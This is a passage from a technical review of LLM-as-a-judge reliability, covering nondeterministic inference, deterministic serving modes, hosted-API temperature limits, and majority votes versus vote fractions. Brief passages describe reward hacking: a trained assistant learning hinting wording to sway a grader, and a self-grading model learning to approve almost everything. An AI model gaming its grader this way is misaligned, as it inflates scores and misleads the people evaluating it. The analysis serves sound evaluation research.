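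FP32 uses twice as much memory as BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this reduced the share of problems with diverging answers to below 3.4% while using 34% less memory than full FP32. Greater precision makes changed tokens rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Batch-invariant kernels prevent them on a fixed setup but, according to the same paper, can still give different results on different types of GPU.

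Mixture-of-experts models add another possible cause of randomness, because a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference could send the token to a different one and change the logits by much more than rounding alone. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can accept from each batch, so other users' tokens could affect which experts process a given token. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies these capacity limits as an obstacle to deterministic serving but doesn't test any mixture-of-experts models.

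The Qwen model in the 1,000-request experiment is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant kernels were enough to make its outputs identical, so expert routing can't have been an independent source of variation there. Outsiders can't inspect the routing or replace the kernels in closed commercial models, so it is conjecture whether routing contributes to the variation in those models.

Most explanations of why commercial graders' verdicts vary at temperature zero are also unproven. Yagubyan names floating-point variation and batching as a likely cause of the remaining flips, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives a similar explanation, also as a likely one, but neither demonstrates it. This mechanism also doesn't explain why, in Ayyagari's tests, some judges varied about 40 times as much as others on the same cloud platform. Differences in the number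 of near-ties and in the provider's serving setup could both contribute.

Changing the model version can also change the verdict, because different weights produce different logits. Evaluators who run an open-weight model can keep the same weights indefinitely, but those who use a hosted model depend on the provider to keep the version available and not change the serving system.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

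Within a year of the Thinking Machines post, vLLM and SGLang, another major open-source serving program, both offered deterministic modes, though neither is on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still describes the feature as a beta. It lists the NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware the feature works on and dozens of models developers have tested it with, including mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. The mode turns off some optimizations and restricts how several GPUs combine their results.

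LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's deterministic mode. In 50 trials per test with Qwen3 8B, normal serving gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with its two faster attention kernels, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab. But LMSYS generated 1,024 to 8,192 tokens per request and Thinking Machines Lab only about 100, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better code.

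LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At launch it supported only dense models, which use the whole network for every token, but SGLang's current documentation includes a mixture-of-experts example.

These modes still have gaps. Qin and colleagues compared the complete sets of logits that a server produced for the same text under different conditions, counting a pair as a match only if every bit was equal. They varied the batch, divided the prompt into chunks, and compared reading a finished text with generating it token by token. They also tested what happens when the server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request with the same opening. Their results with FlashAttention 3, one of the available attention kernels, were:

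| Serving mode | Model | Batch | Chunks | Reading or generating | Reused calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama 3.1 8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| vLLM, default | Gemma 3 4B | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
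| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |

On Llama, both modes worked perfectly with this attention kernel. With the Triton kernel, SGLang matched only three of the 384 pairs that compared reading with generating. On Gemma, both modes failed some comparisons in every category. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so an evaluator should check that list and test the exact configuration before relying on a single call. Requiring the logits to match is a strict standard, though, and most mismatches won't change the next token.

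The final column matters especially for repeated grading. When someone sends the same grader prompt nine times, the server may compute it from scratch for the first call and reuse stored calculations for the other eight. This difference alone can change the logits in a default serving mode, even if no one else is using the machine.

In tests of Vosti, Qin and colleagues' system, all 5,488 pairs they compared across seven models matched. Vosti uses the same kernel settings at every load, and it uses formal proofs to check that batching and stored calculations can't affect the result. The guarantee applies only while the model and setup stay fixed. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models. In the main speed tests, it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than the ordinary serving modes in a simulated multi-turn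 workload.

Other researchers try to avoid the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang generated a total of 931 tokens per second when 11 requests ran normally, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed deterministic output. Their system, LLM-42, generates text with ordinary kernels and then recomputes it in windows of fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the last matching token. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need deterministic output skip the check.

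*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes so that standard kernels always add numbers in the same order. It reports 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving. The method works best when many requests run at once and all must be deterministic, which would often be the case on a server dedicated to grading.

Even the slower deterministic methods use less compute than voting, which requires a separate call for each of its three or nine votes. In LMSYS's tests, a deterministic call took about 1.3 times as long as an ordinary one. In Gond and colleagues' unfavourable case, generating a token took about 2.2 times as long. If an evaluator needs only repeatability and the grader is an open-weight model, a deterministic mode provides it with less compute than voting.

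### What hosted services allow

Users of hosted models can't switch on batch-invariant kernels. At most, they have been able to set a temperature and a seed, the starting value for generating random numbers. The seed determines the random numbers but not the probabilities. Suppose the answer is "yes" when the random number is below the probability of "yes", and "no" otherwise. If the random number is 0.6695, the answer is "yes" when the probability is 0.670 and "no" when rounding lowers it to 0.669. A fixed seed therefore guarantees a fixed answer only if the logits are also fixed.

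OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat outputs with the same seed. Its responses include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the serving configuration and may change a few times a year. OpenAI says outputs will mostly be identical when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older Chat Completions interface and doesn't offer it in the newer Responses interface.

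Temperature is becoming unavailable too. OpenAI's reference documentation warns that its newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a developer's table shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature with reasoning turned off. LiteLLM, a library that forwards requests to many providers, tells users to leave the temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it.

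Anthropic has made a similar change. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, according to the developer guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). The guide also reports Anthropic's statement that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

An evaluator who gets an error at least knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the service, which also passes requests to several providers, will ignore the temperature for that model. Someone who sends a temperature of zero through OpenRouter can therefore receive verdicts sampled at the default temperature without warning.

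The same problem can be hard to see in published results. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, omits the temperature parameter for reasoning models that don't accept zero, but reports their results under temperature zero with an asterisk. The asterisk discloses the exception, but a reader who misses it would think those models had decoded greedily.

For many of the strongest graders, an evaluator can't remove the randomness. Saving each response records the reasoning and verdict, which is enough for some audits, but it doesn't let anyone else reproduce the verdict. Reproducing it requires a grader whose weights, software and hardware the evaluator can keep fixed.

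### Why a repeatable verdict can still be arbitrary

The main objection to this approach is that it makes a grader's verdict on a borderline criterion repeatable but no better justified. For example, a batch-invariant server might grade 1,000 criteria at temperature 1, each with its own fixed seed and a probability p = 0.8 of "satisfied". If the seeds act as independent draws, about 200 verdicts will be "not satisfied", although "satisfied" is the more likely verdict on every criterion. A second run will return the same 200, so disagreement between runs falls from 32% to zero, but the number of verdicts that differ from the more likely one doesn't change. Nine-vote majorities would reduce that number to about 20.

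Greedy decoding removes the choice of seed, but rounding can still decide a near-tie between tokens in the grader's reasoning. A batch-invariant server adds numbers in a fixed order, so it resolves the tie the same way every time. A different GPU, or a kernel that splits the sums into parts of a different size, could resolve it the other way just as repeatably. Neither order makes the verdict more faithful to the criterion. If the greedy verdict is the one the grader gives less often when sampled, a deterministic setup will repeat it on every run.

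Determinism can also hide which criteria are borderline. Nine ordinary samples may split, but nine deterministic repeats agree whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. This can happen by accident in SGLang, whose deterministic mode uses 42 as the seed unless the user supplies another. An evaluator who turns on that mode, sets the temperature to 1 and takes nine votes without changing the seed will get the same verdict nine times.

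*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against deterministic inference in general, claiming that variation in a model's outputs is worth keeping. Yuan and colleagues set out to make LLM results reproducible, but they recommend sampling several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars when the budget allows. For evaluators who can afford only a single run, they recommend greedy decoding in FP32.

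Supporters of determinism can accept that a repeatable verdict may not be the grader's most common one, because repeatability is useful either way. A developer who reruns a test suite wants to know that a new failure came from a change to the system being tested, not from the grader. An auditor wants to reproduce a disputed decision before arguing about whether it was right.

An evaluator can also combine determinism with voting by grading a criterion under nine different seeds on a batch-invariant server. Each seed gives a separate sample, so the majority still approaches the modal verdict, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce the tally. At LMSYS's average slowdown, the nine calls would take about as long as 12 ordinary ones.

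## The case for keeping the vote fraction instead of the majority

A majority vote over nine calls records which side won but discards the margin. A 5–4 split and a 9–0 sweep both become "satisfied", although they suggest graders with very different probabilities of returning yes. A grader with a 0.95 probability of returning yes gives nine yeses 63% of the time and a 5–4 split less than 0.1% of the time. Supporters of the vote fraction argue that the evaluator shouldn't discard information the calls have already produced. They would record 0.56 for the split and 1.00 for the sweep, then add up these fractions instead of the majority verdicts.

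### Ten criteria with p = 0.6

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and the grader has p = 0.6 on every one. The table shows the expected total.

| Votes per criterion | Majority verdicts | Vote fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 101 | 9.8 | 6.0 |

When p = 0.6 on every criterion, majority voting drives the score towards 10 as votes are added, because "satisfied" is the most common verdict on each one. If p were 0.4, majority voting would drive the score towards 0, while the vote fractions would give an average score of 4. A response with p = 0.95 on every criterion also gets a majority score close to 10, so with enough votes it scores the same as the response with p = 0.6. With vote fractions, the two responses average 9.5 and 6.

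Which score is better depends on what the 60% means. If every criterion has a definite answer and the grader reaches it more often than not, 10 is the right score. If the verdicts vary because the response only just meets each criterion, 10 hides a weakness in the response.

### Bias and variance

Score each call 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "not satisfied". The expected value of one call is p, so the expected value of an average over n calls is also p. The vote fraction is therefore an unbiased estimate of p for any number of calls. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the expected square is also p, and the variance of one call is p − p², or p(1−p). The variances of n independent calls add up to np(1−p), and dividing the total by n divides its variance by n²:

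$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The square root of this is the standard error.

| Pass probability p | 5 calls | 9 calls | 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 0.134 | 0.100 | 0.060 |

With three or more votes, the majority verdict is a biased estimate of p unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. When p is near one half, the majority is also noisier than the fraction. In the ten-criterion example, the total has a standard deviation of 1.55 points with one call per criterion. Using the fraction of nine votes reduces this to 0.52, while using the majority reduces it only to 1.40 and shifts the average total by 1.3 points. When p is close to 0 or 1, the majority varies less than the fraction. For one criterion with p = 0.9 and nine votes, the standard deviation is 0.03 for the majority and 0.10 for the fraction.

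The comparison changes if the target is the gold label instead of p. Suppose the correct verdict is "satisfied", counted as 1. The expected squared error of a majority verdict is then the probability that it is wrong. For the fraction it is (1−p)² + p(1−p)/n, the squared bias plus the variance. With nine votes:

| Pass probability p | Error of majority | Error of fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.733 | 0.387 |
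| 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.187 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.058 |

The majority does better once p is above roughly 0.68, where the grader clearly favours the correct verdict. Below that, the fraction does better because it turns a split vote into an intermediate score instead of rounding it to a single verdict.

Noise also shrinks when an evaluator averages over criteria. For K equally weighted criteria, each graded in n independent calls, the variance of the average fraction is

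$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4nK}$$

In the example, the standard error falls from 0.163 for one criterion to 0.052 for the average of all ten. The bound depends only on the total number of calls, nK, so grading 90 criteria once each gives an average about as precise as grading ten similar criteria nine times each. With 1,000 criteria, one call each (a vote fraction with n = 1) keeps the standard error below 1.6 points out of 100, so an evaluator who wants only the average of a large benchmark may not need to repeat any calls.

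Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) prove the one-verdict version of this result in *Soft-SVeRL*, with a limit of 1/(4K). They warn that it assumes independent errors, while a real grader's errors on different items may be correlated.

### G-Eval and the expected score

Keeping the whole distribution of a grader's answers is an older idea than most rubric graders. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, asked OpenAI's models to rate texts, including news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. They noticed that one digit, such as 3, often dominated the ratings, and that the models gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals. Many summaries therefore tied. Their solution was to weight each possible score s<sub>i</sub> by its probability:

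$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings at temperature 1 and used their frequencies as estimates. If 12 of the 20 ratings were 3, seven were 4 and one was 2, the expected score would be 3.3, while the most common rating would be 3. On a scale with only 0 and 1, the expected score is p, the probability of a 1, and the 20-sample estimate of p is the vote fraction.

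The evidence that weighting helped was mixed. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, it raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with the human scores from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to their version of tau, which handles ties in a way that favors coarse scores.

### Reading the probability from one call

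If the grader gives its verdict without reasoning first and the service returns token probabilities, one call is enough to calculate p. With 0.60 on "yes", 0.30 on "no" and the rest on other tokens, p is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. A vote fraction from any finite number of calls only estimates this value.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this method on science answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. With Qwen3 8B as the grader, choosing the more probable of "Yes" and "No" scored 0.756 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, while generated verdicts scored 0.609. Part of the gap could come from unreadable generated answers, which token probabilities avoid. With the 1.7B version, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.449 and 0.443.

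The number means something else if the grader reasons first, because p then averages over every line of reasoning r that the grader might follow:

$$p = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

A single call reveals only P(yes | r), the probability of "yes" given the reasoning r in that call. That reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the grader gives it. In the coding-assistant example, suppose two-thirds of the grader's explanations focus on the refusal and end with a 0.99 probability of "yes", while the rest mention the disclosed rule and end with 0.01. Then p is about 0.66, but one call gives either 0.99 or 0.01, which is hardly more informative than a single vote. Averaging the token probabilities from nine calls would reduce the variance by only about 4% compared with counting the nine verdicts.

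Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They asked GPT-4o to score responses from 1 to 9, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the standard deviation of the score token's distribution. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o had to name the better of two responses, reasoning reduced the average from 0.065 to 0.002. An evaluator who reads 0.99 from a reasoning grader may therefore think that many explanations support the verdict when the grader has only committed to one.

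### Tests of the mean against the mode

The same researchers compared the mean of a judge's distribution with its mode, the single most likely judgment. They tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,985 RewardBench pairs and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the better response and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and subsets of the data.

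Most of the benefit of using the mean instead of the mode seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored each response separately, without reasoning, the modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so scoring 0.72 on those pairs instead should add 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

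This result carries over only partly to rubrics. A single criterion often produces ties, because all responses that pass it get the same score, so fractions could help there. But a total over 10 or 20 criteria with different weights already separates most responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi also calculated their means from token probabilities, not from repeated calls. A fraction from nine votes would break ties too, but some of the resulting differences would be noise.

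When the four judges scored one response at a time, removing their reasoning raised the mean's accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the mode. But the gain for GPT-4o's mean was only 0.6 points, and reasoning helped the smaller judges when they compared two responses directly. If a grader needs to reason, the evaluator will have to get the distribution from repeated calls.

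### Fractions as training rewards

Many reinforcement learning methods learn from differences between responses to the same prompt. GRPO, for example, samples a group of responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four responses have p = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 on a criterion, vote fractions from enough calls preserve their order, but majority voting gives all four full credit, so the model learns nothing from that criterion.

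A single binary verdict and a nine-vote fraction both have an expected value of p, the probability that the grader passes the response. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies each response's reward by the direction that would make the response more likely, so the expected update depends only on the expected reward. Replacing a single verdict with the fraction therefore makes training less noisy without changing its objective, whereas using the majority does change the objective because the expected reward is no longer p.

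However, GRPO usually divides the differences within a group by their standard deviation, which can magnify small differences between vote fractions. Suppose four responses all have p = 0.95 on the only criterion, and nine votes give them fractions of 8/9, 1, 1 and 1. After the division, the first response receives −1.73 and the others +0.58, the same values as if the first had failed all nine votes. About five in six groups of four such responses would contain differences caused only by noise. A nine-vote majority would almost always correctly give the four responses equal rewards. The effect is weaker when many criteria contribute to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns of a similar problem, in which normalizing within a group can stretch small differences into full credit even though every response fails an essential criterion.

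The experiments so far don't isolate the effect of using fractions. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained copies of Qwen3 4B on science questions, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. Some judges were probes, small classifiers trained on GPT-4o's labels to estimate the probability that a criterion was satisfied from a model's internal activations. Another, Qwen3 8B, gave binary verdicts. GPT-4o then graded the trained models.

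| Reward judge | Reward per criterion | Rubric score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | Fractional | 0.562 |
| Qwen3 1.7B probe | Fractional | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B probe | Fractional | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B probe | Fractional | 0.506 |
| Qwen3 8B verdicts | Binary | 0.594 |

The best fractional reward beat the binary one, but it came from a different, specially trained judge. At 8B, where both judges use the same underlying model, the binary reward did better. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave more rewards near the ends of the scale, leaving GRPO less variation to learn from. If so, a fractional reward has little advantage when the judge's scores are nearly all extreme.

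*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to repeated voting. Its judge, Qwen2.5 72B, scored each response 25 times from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, at a temperature of 1.3. The researchers averaged the scores for each item and combined the averages into a weighted total. They kept only the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item, to avoid training on trivial differences, and trained a 7B model to prefer the response with the higher total in each pair.

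Cutting the number of scores from 25 to five reduced grading time from 92 hours to 40 on a machine with eight GPUs. Results on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and InFoBench, were similar with three, five, ten or 25 scores. On a third, FollowBench, fewer scores gave less consistent gains, with significant losses on constraints about content and situation. The researchers infer that precise averages matter mainly for difficult or ambiguous requirements. The experiment supports averaging more scores, but it doesn't show that averaging works better than voting, because they didn't train a model on the most common score for comparison.

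In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that compares a response with a reference answer. Their binary reward is the verifier's verdict, and their soft reward is the probability of the verdict token. They report that soft rewards from a model produce more robust policies than binary rewards from fixed rules, but this comparison changes the checker as well as the form of the reward. They also tried a soft reward that needs no model, based on word overlap between the response and the reference. Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness, so the finer scale did not help. Training on this reward left math accuracy at 41.7%, below the untrained model's 43.4%, while training on a simple check for the reference answer in the response raised it to 57.2%.

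A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same votes, one on the fractions and the other on the majorities.

### Objections to keeping the fraction

Some uses need a yes-or-no verdict, such as a data filter that keeps or drops each example or a release check that passes or blocks a system. Peng and colleagues kept their benchmark binary because people can label yes-or-no criteria reproducibly, while a graded scale needs extra design and more subjective calibration. Haldar and Hockenmaier's evidence for majority voting also comes from a binary task, in which the judge labeled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source.

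An evaluator can still store the fraction and apply a threshold when a decision is needed. Dash and colleagues do this for each checklist item before averaging across items, so the "soft" reward in their title gives partial credit for meeting some of the items, not for getting some of the votes on an item. The threshold doesn't have to be one half. If a false "satisfied" is harmful, the evaluator could require eight yeses out of nine. A criterion with p = 0.6 would then pass 7% of the time, compared with 73% under a simple majority, while one with p = 0.95 would still pass 93% of the time. An evaluator who kept only the majority verdict couldn't apply the stricter rule later.

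A more serious objection is that the vote fraction estimates how often the grader returns yes, not how likely the response is to satisfy the criterion. In the coding-assistant example, the fraction is 0.67 even though the reply plainly disclosed the hidden rule. Changing the temperature can also change the fraction for the same response. Readers may still take 0.67 to mean a 67% chance that the criterion is met, much as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) treats its judge's scores for each criterion as probabilities that the criterion holds.

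An evaluator can use the fraction as a probability only after checking it against labels, for example by collecting criteria with fractions near 0.67 and seeing whether about two-thirds of them are satisfied. The fractions may stop matching the labels as a model trains. Dash and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model grades its own responses and learns to say yes to almost everything. The fractions then approach 1, which looks like certainty, but in their experiment accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

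Partial credit can also reward ambiguity. The coding assistant might learn to say that it can't share the key "because of how this workspace is set up", which hints at the hidden rule without quoting it. If this raises p, the probability of a passing verdict, from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected vote fraction rises by 0.3. Taking the majority of nine votes reduces that gain only slightly, to 0.27. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.20 to the expected fraction but 0.47 to the expected majority verdict, so the majority gives a stronger incentive to sway the grader when p is near one half.

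Designers who want partial credit can define it explicitly. For criteria that need judgment, the judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* assigns 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means partial credit. A vote fraction of 0.5 could mean that the response half meets the criterion, or that it clearly violates the criterion and the grader misses the violation in half of its calls.

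## How temperature changes verdicts and how much flipping remains at zero

Both the majority and the vote fraction depend on p, which depends on the temperature. Lowering the temperature costs nothing, so many evaluators set it to zero before they consider paying for repeated calls. At zero, some graders settle on the verdict they already gave most often, but a grader that reasons before giving its verdict can settle on the other one.

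### Two graders at four temperatures

Suppose a grader answers with a single token and says "yes" with probability 0.7 at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so the probability of "yes" becomes 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.2.

For this grader, lowering the temperature can replace extra votes. One call at temperature 0.2 misses the modal verdict 1.4% of the time, and matching that rate at temperature 1 would take a majority vote over 27 calls. However, the vote fraction loses most of its information at the lower temperature. Nine calls at 0.2 are unanimous 88% of the time, although the grader was split 70–30 at temperature 1.

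Now suppose a grader writes an explanation first and has three ways to open it. The likeliest opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "no". The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to "yes". Sampling at temperature 1 gives "yes" 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the likeliest opening and therefore always gives "no". If each opening is a single token and nothing after it affects the verdict, the pass probability at temperature T is

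$$p(T) = \frac{2 \times 0.3^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 2 \times 0.3^{1/T}}$$

| Temperature | p, single-token grader | p, reasoning grader | Minority share, reasoning grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the reasoning grader less consistent. Its most common verdict changes from "yes" to "no" at a temperature of about 0.42, and below that the grader becomes more consistent again. A developer who compared only the flip rates at 1 and 0 would see a drop from 40% to zero and wouldn't notice that the most common verdict had reversed. The example doesn't specify which verdict is correct.

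Real explanations branch at many tokens, not one, so this example shows what can happen and not how often it does.

### From the default temperature to zero

Most comparisons find that verdicts repeat more often at lower temperatures. According to Norman and colleagues, earlier test–retest studies found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) measured judges' reliability with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychological testing. Ayyagari reports that omega fell as the temperature rose.

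Yagubyan found a large drop with two OpenAI judges. The test used 29 tasks in ten categories, from coding to ethics, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, and the judges' scores for them averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero.

| Judge | Minority share at temperature 1 | Minority share at temperature 0 |
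|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

A small part of the drop comes from the shorter run. On a question where a judge is evenly split, the minority share averages 44% over 50 trials but only 38% over ten, because short runs are more often lopsided by chance. This effect is far too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's improvement.

The flips that remain at zero are harder to interpret, because the order of the two responses probably still varied. Yagubyan randomized the order in the main trials and describes the later test as a repeat of the same comparison, without mentioning a fixed order. Yagubyan's recommended protocol for temperature zero also uses random order. If the order did vary, a judge with no randomness could still appear to flip. For example, if it always picked whichever response came first, a tally by response would show an average minority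 share of 38% over ten trials.

GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict at temperature zero on seven of the 29 questions, with an average minority share of about 33% on those seven and 50% on the worst. Its overall rate of 7.9% could arise if the verdicts on just six questions depended entirely on which response was shown first. Rounding could produce a similar pattern, and the published figures don't distinguish between these two causes. It is also unclear what Yagubyan counted, because "A" means the response shown first in one table and GPT-4o-mini's response in the discussion of limitations. If the verdicts were counted by position, a judge that consistently prefers the same response will appear to flip whenever the order changes.

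A test on rubric criteria avoids this problem because the judge sees only one response. In *LifeSearch*, a benchmark for agents that write research reports, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran several judges three times on 402 criteria and counted how often all three binary verdicts agreed. Three binary verdicts can split only two to one, so the minority share is a third of the proportion of criteria with a split, and the run-pair disagreement is two-thirds of that proportion.

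| Judge, at high reasoning effort | Temperature | Criteria with a split | Minority share | Run-pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default | 5.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Default | 8.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 3.5% |

At temperature zero, Gemini's verdicts split on eight criteria instead of 22, and DeepSeek's on 21 instead of 35. Average accuracy against human labels barely changed, falling from 84.0% to 83.5% for Gemini and staying at 81.4% for DeepSeek. So if greedy decoding reversed some usual verdicts, as it does for the grader with three openings, the resulting gains and losses in accuracy roughly canceled out.

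Even at the default temperature, these judges gave much more consistent verdicts than Yagubyan's. They are newer models, but the items also differ. Yagubyan picked pairs with no obvious winner, while about 40% of the benchmark's criteria name a specific value, event or document to look for.

Less reasoning mostly went with fewer splits. At temperature zero, DeepSeek split on 3.0% of criteria with reasoning turned off and 5.2% with high effort, and Gemini split on 1.2% with low effort and 2.0% with high. This pattern would be expected if rounding causes the remaining flips. DeepSeek with low effort is an exception at 6.0%, but that is only three more criteria than with high effort.

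*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, like several hosted models already mentioned, rejects a temperature of zero. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading for programming notebooks, required a temperature of at least 1. The researchers graded the same 23 students' homework five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1, which accepts zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.

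We can't attribute that gap to temperature alone, because the models differ too. Identical totals are also hard to achieve when an assignment has many parts. If an assignment had 20 parts, and each had an independent 98% chance of getting the same mark in all five runs, every mark would match for only 67% of students. A grader can therefore mark individual parts consistently and still change a third of the totals.

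### What remains in ten runs at zero

Ayyagari gives the most detailed picture of the flipping that remains at temperature zero. Every judge ran at that setting, so the study doesn't show the effect of lowering the temperature. Four judges evaluated answers from ten models on three benchmarks, and each judge repeated every evaluation ten times. The answers and their order stayed the same across repeats, so position can't explain any of the flips.

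On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a flip there means that on a given question two models change places or move into or out of a tie. The table shows run-pair disagreement. For MT-Bench, it covers only the first of the two turns because the judges saw the second without its context.

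| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

(Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's run on AlpacaEval 2 early to limit spending.)

The judges differ mainly in how many items they change their verdicts on. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, and Haiku on about 0.4% (19 of 5,000). On the items where a judge's verdict did change, the share of run pairs that disagreed was similar for every judge, at 34–40% on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

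That figure depends on how the ten runs split. A nine-to-one split makes 9 of the 45 run pairs disagree (20%), and a five-to-five split makes 25 disagree (56%). If every split from one to nine votes for a given verdict were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, close to what Ayyagari found. Among the Arena-Hard comparisons where Gemini's verdict varied, only 26% had a single dissenting run, and half split seven to three or closer.

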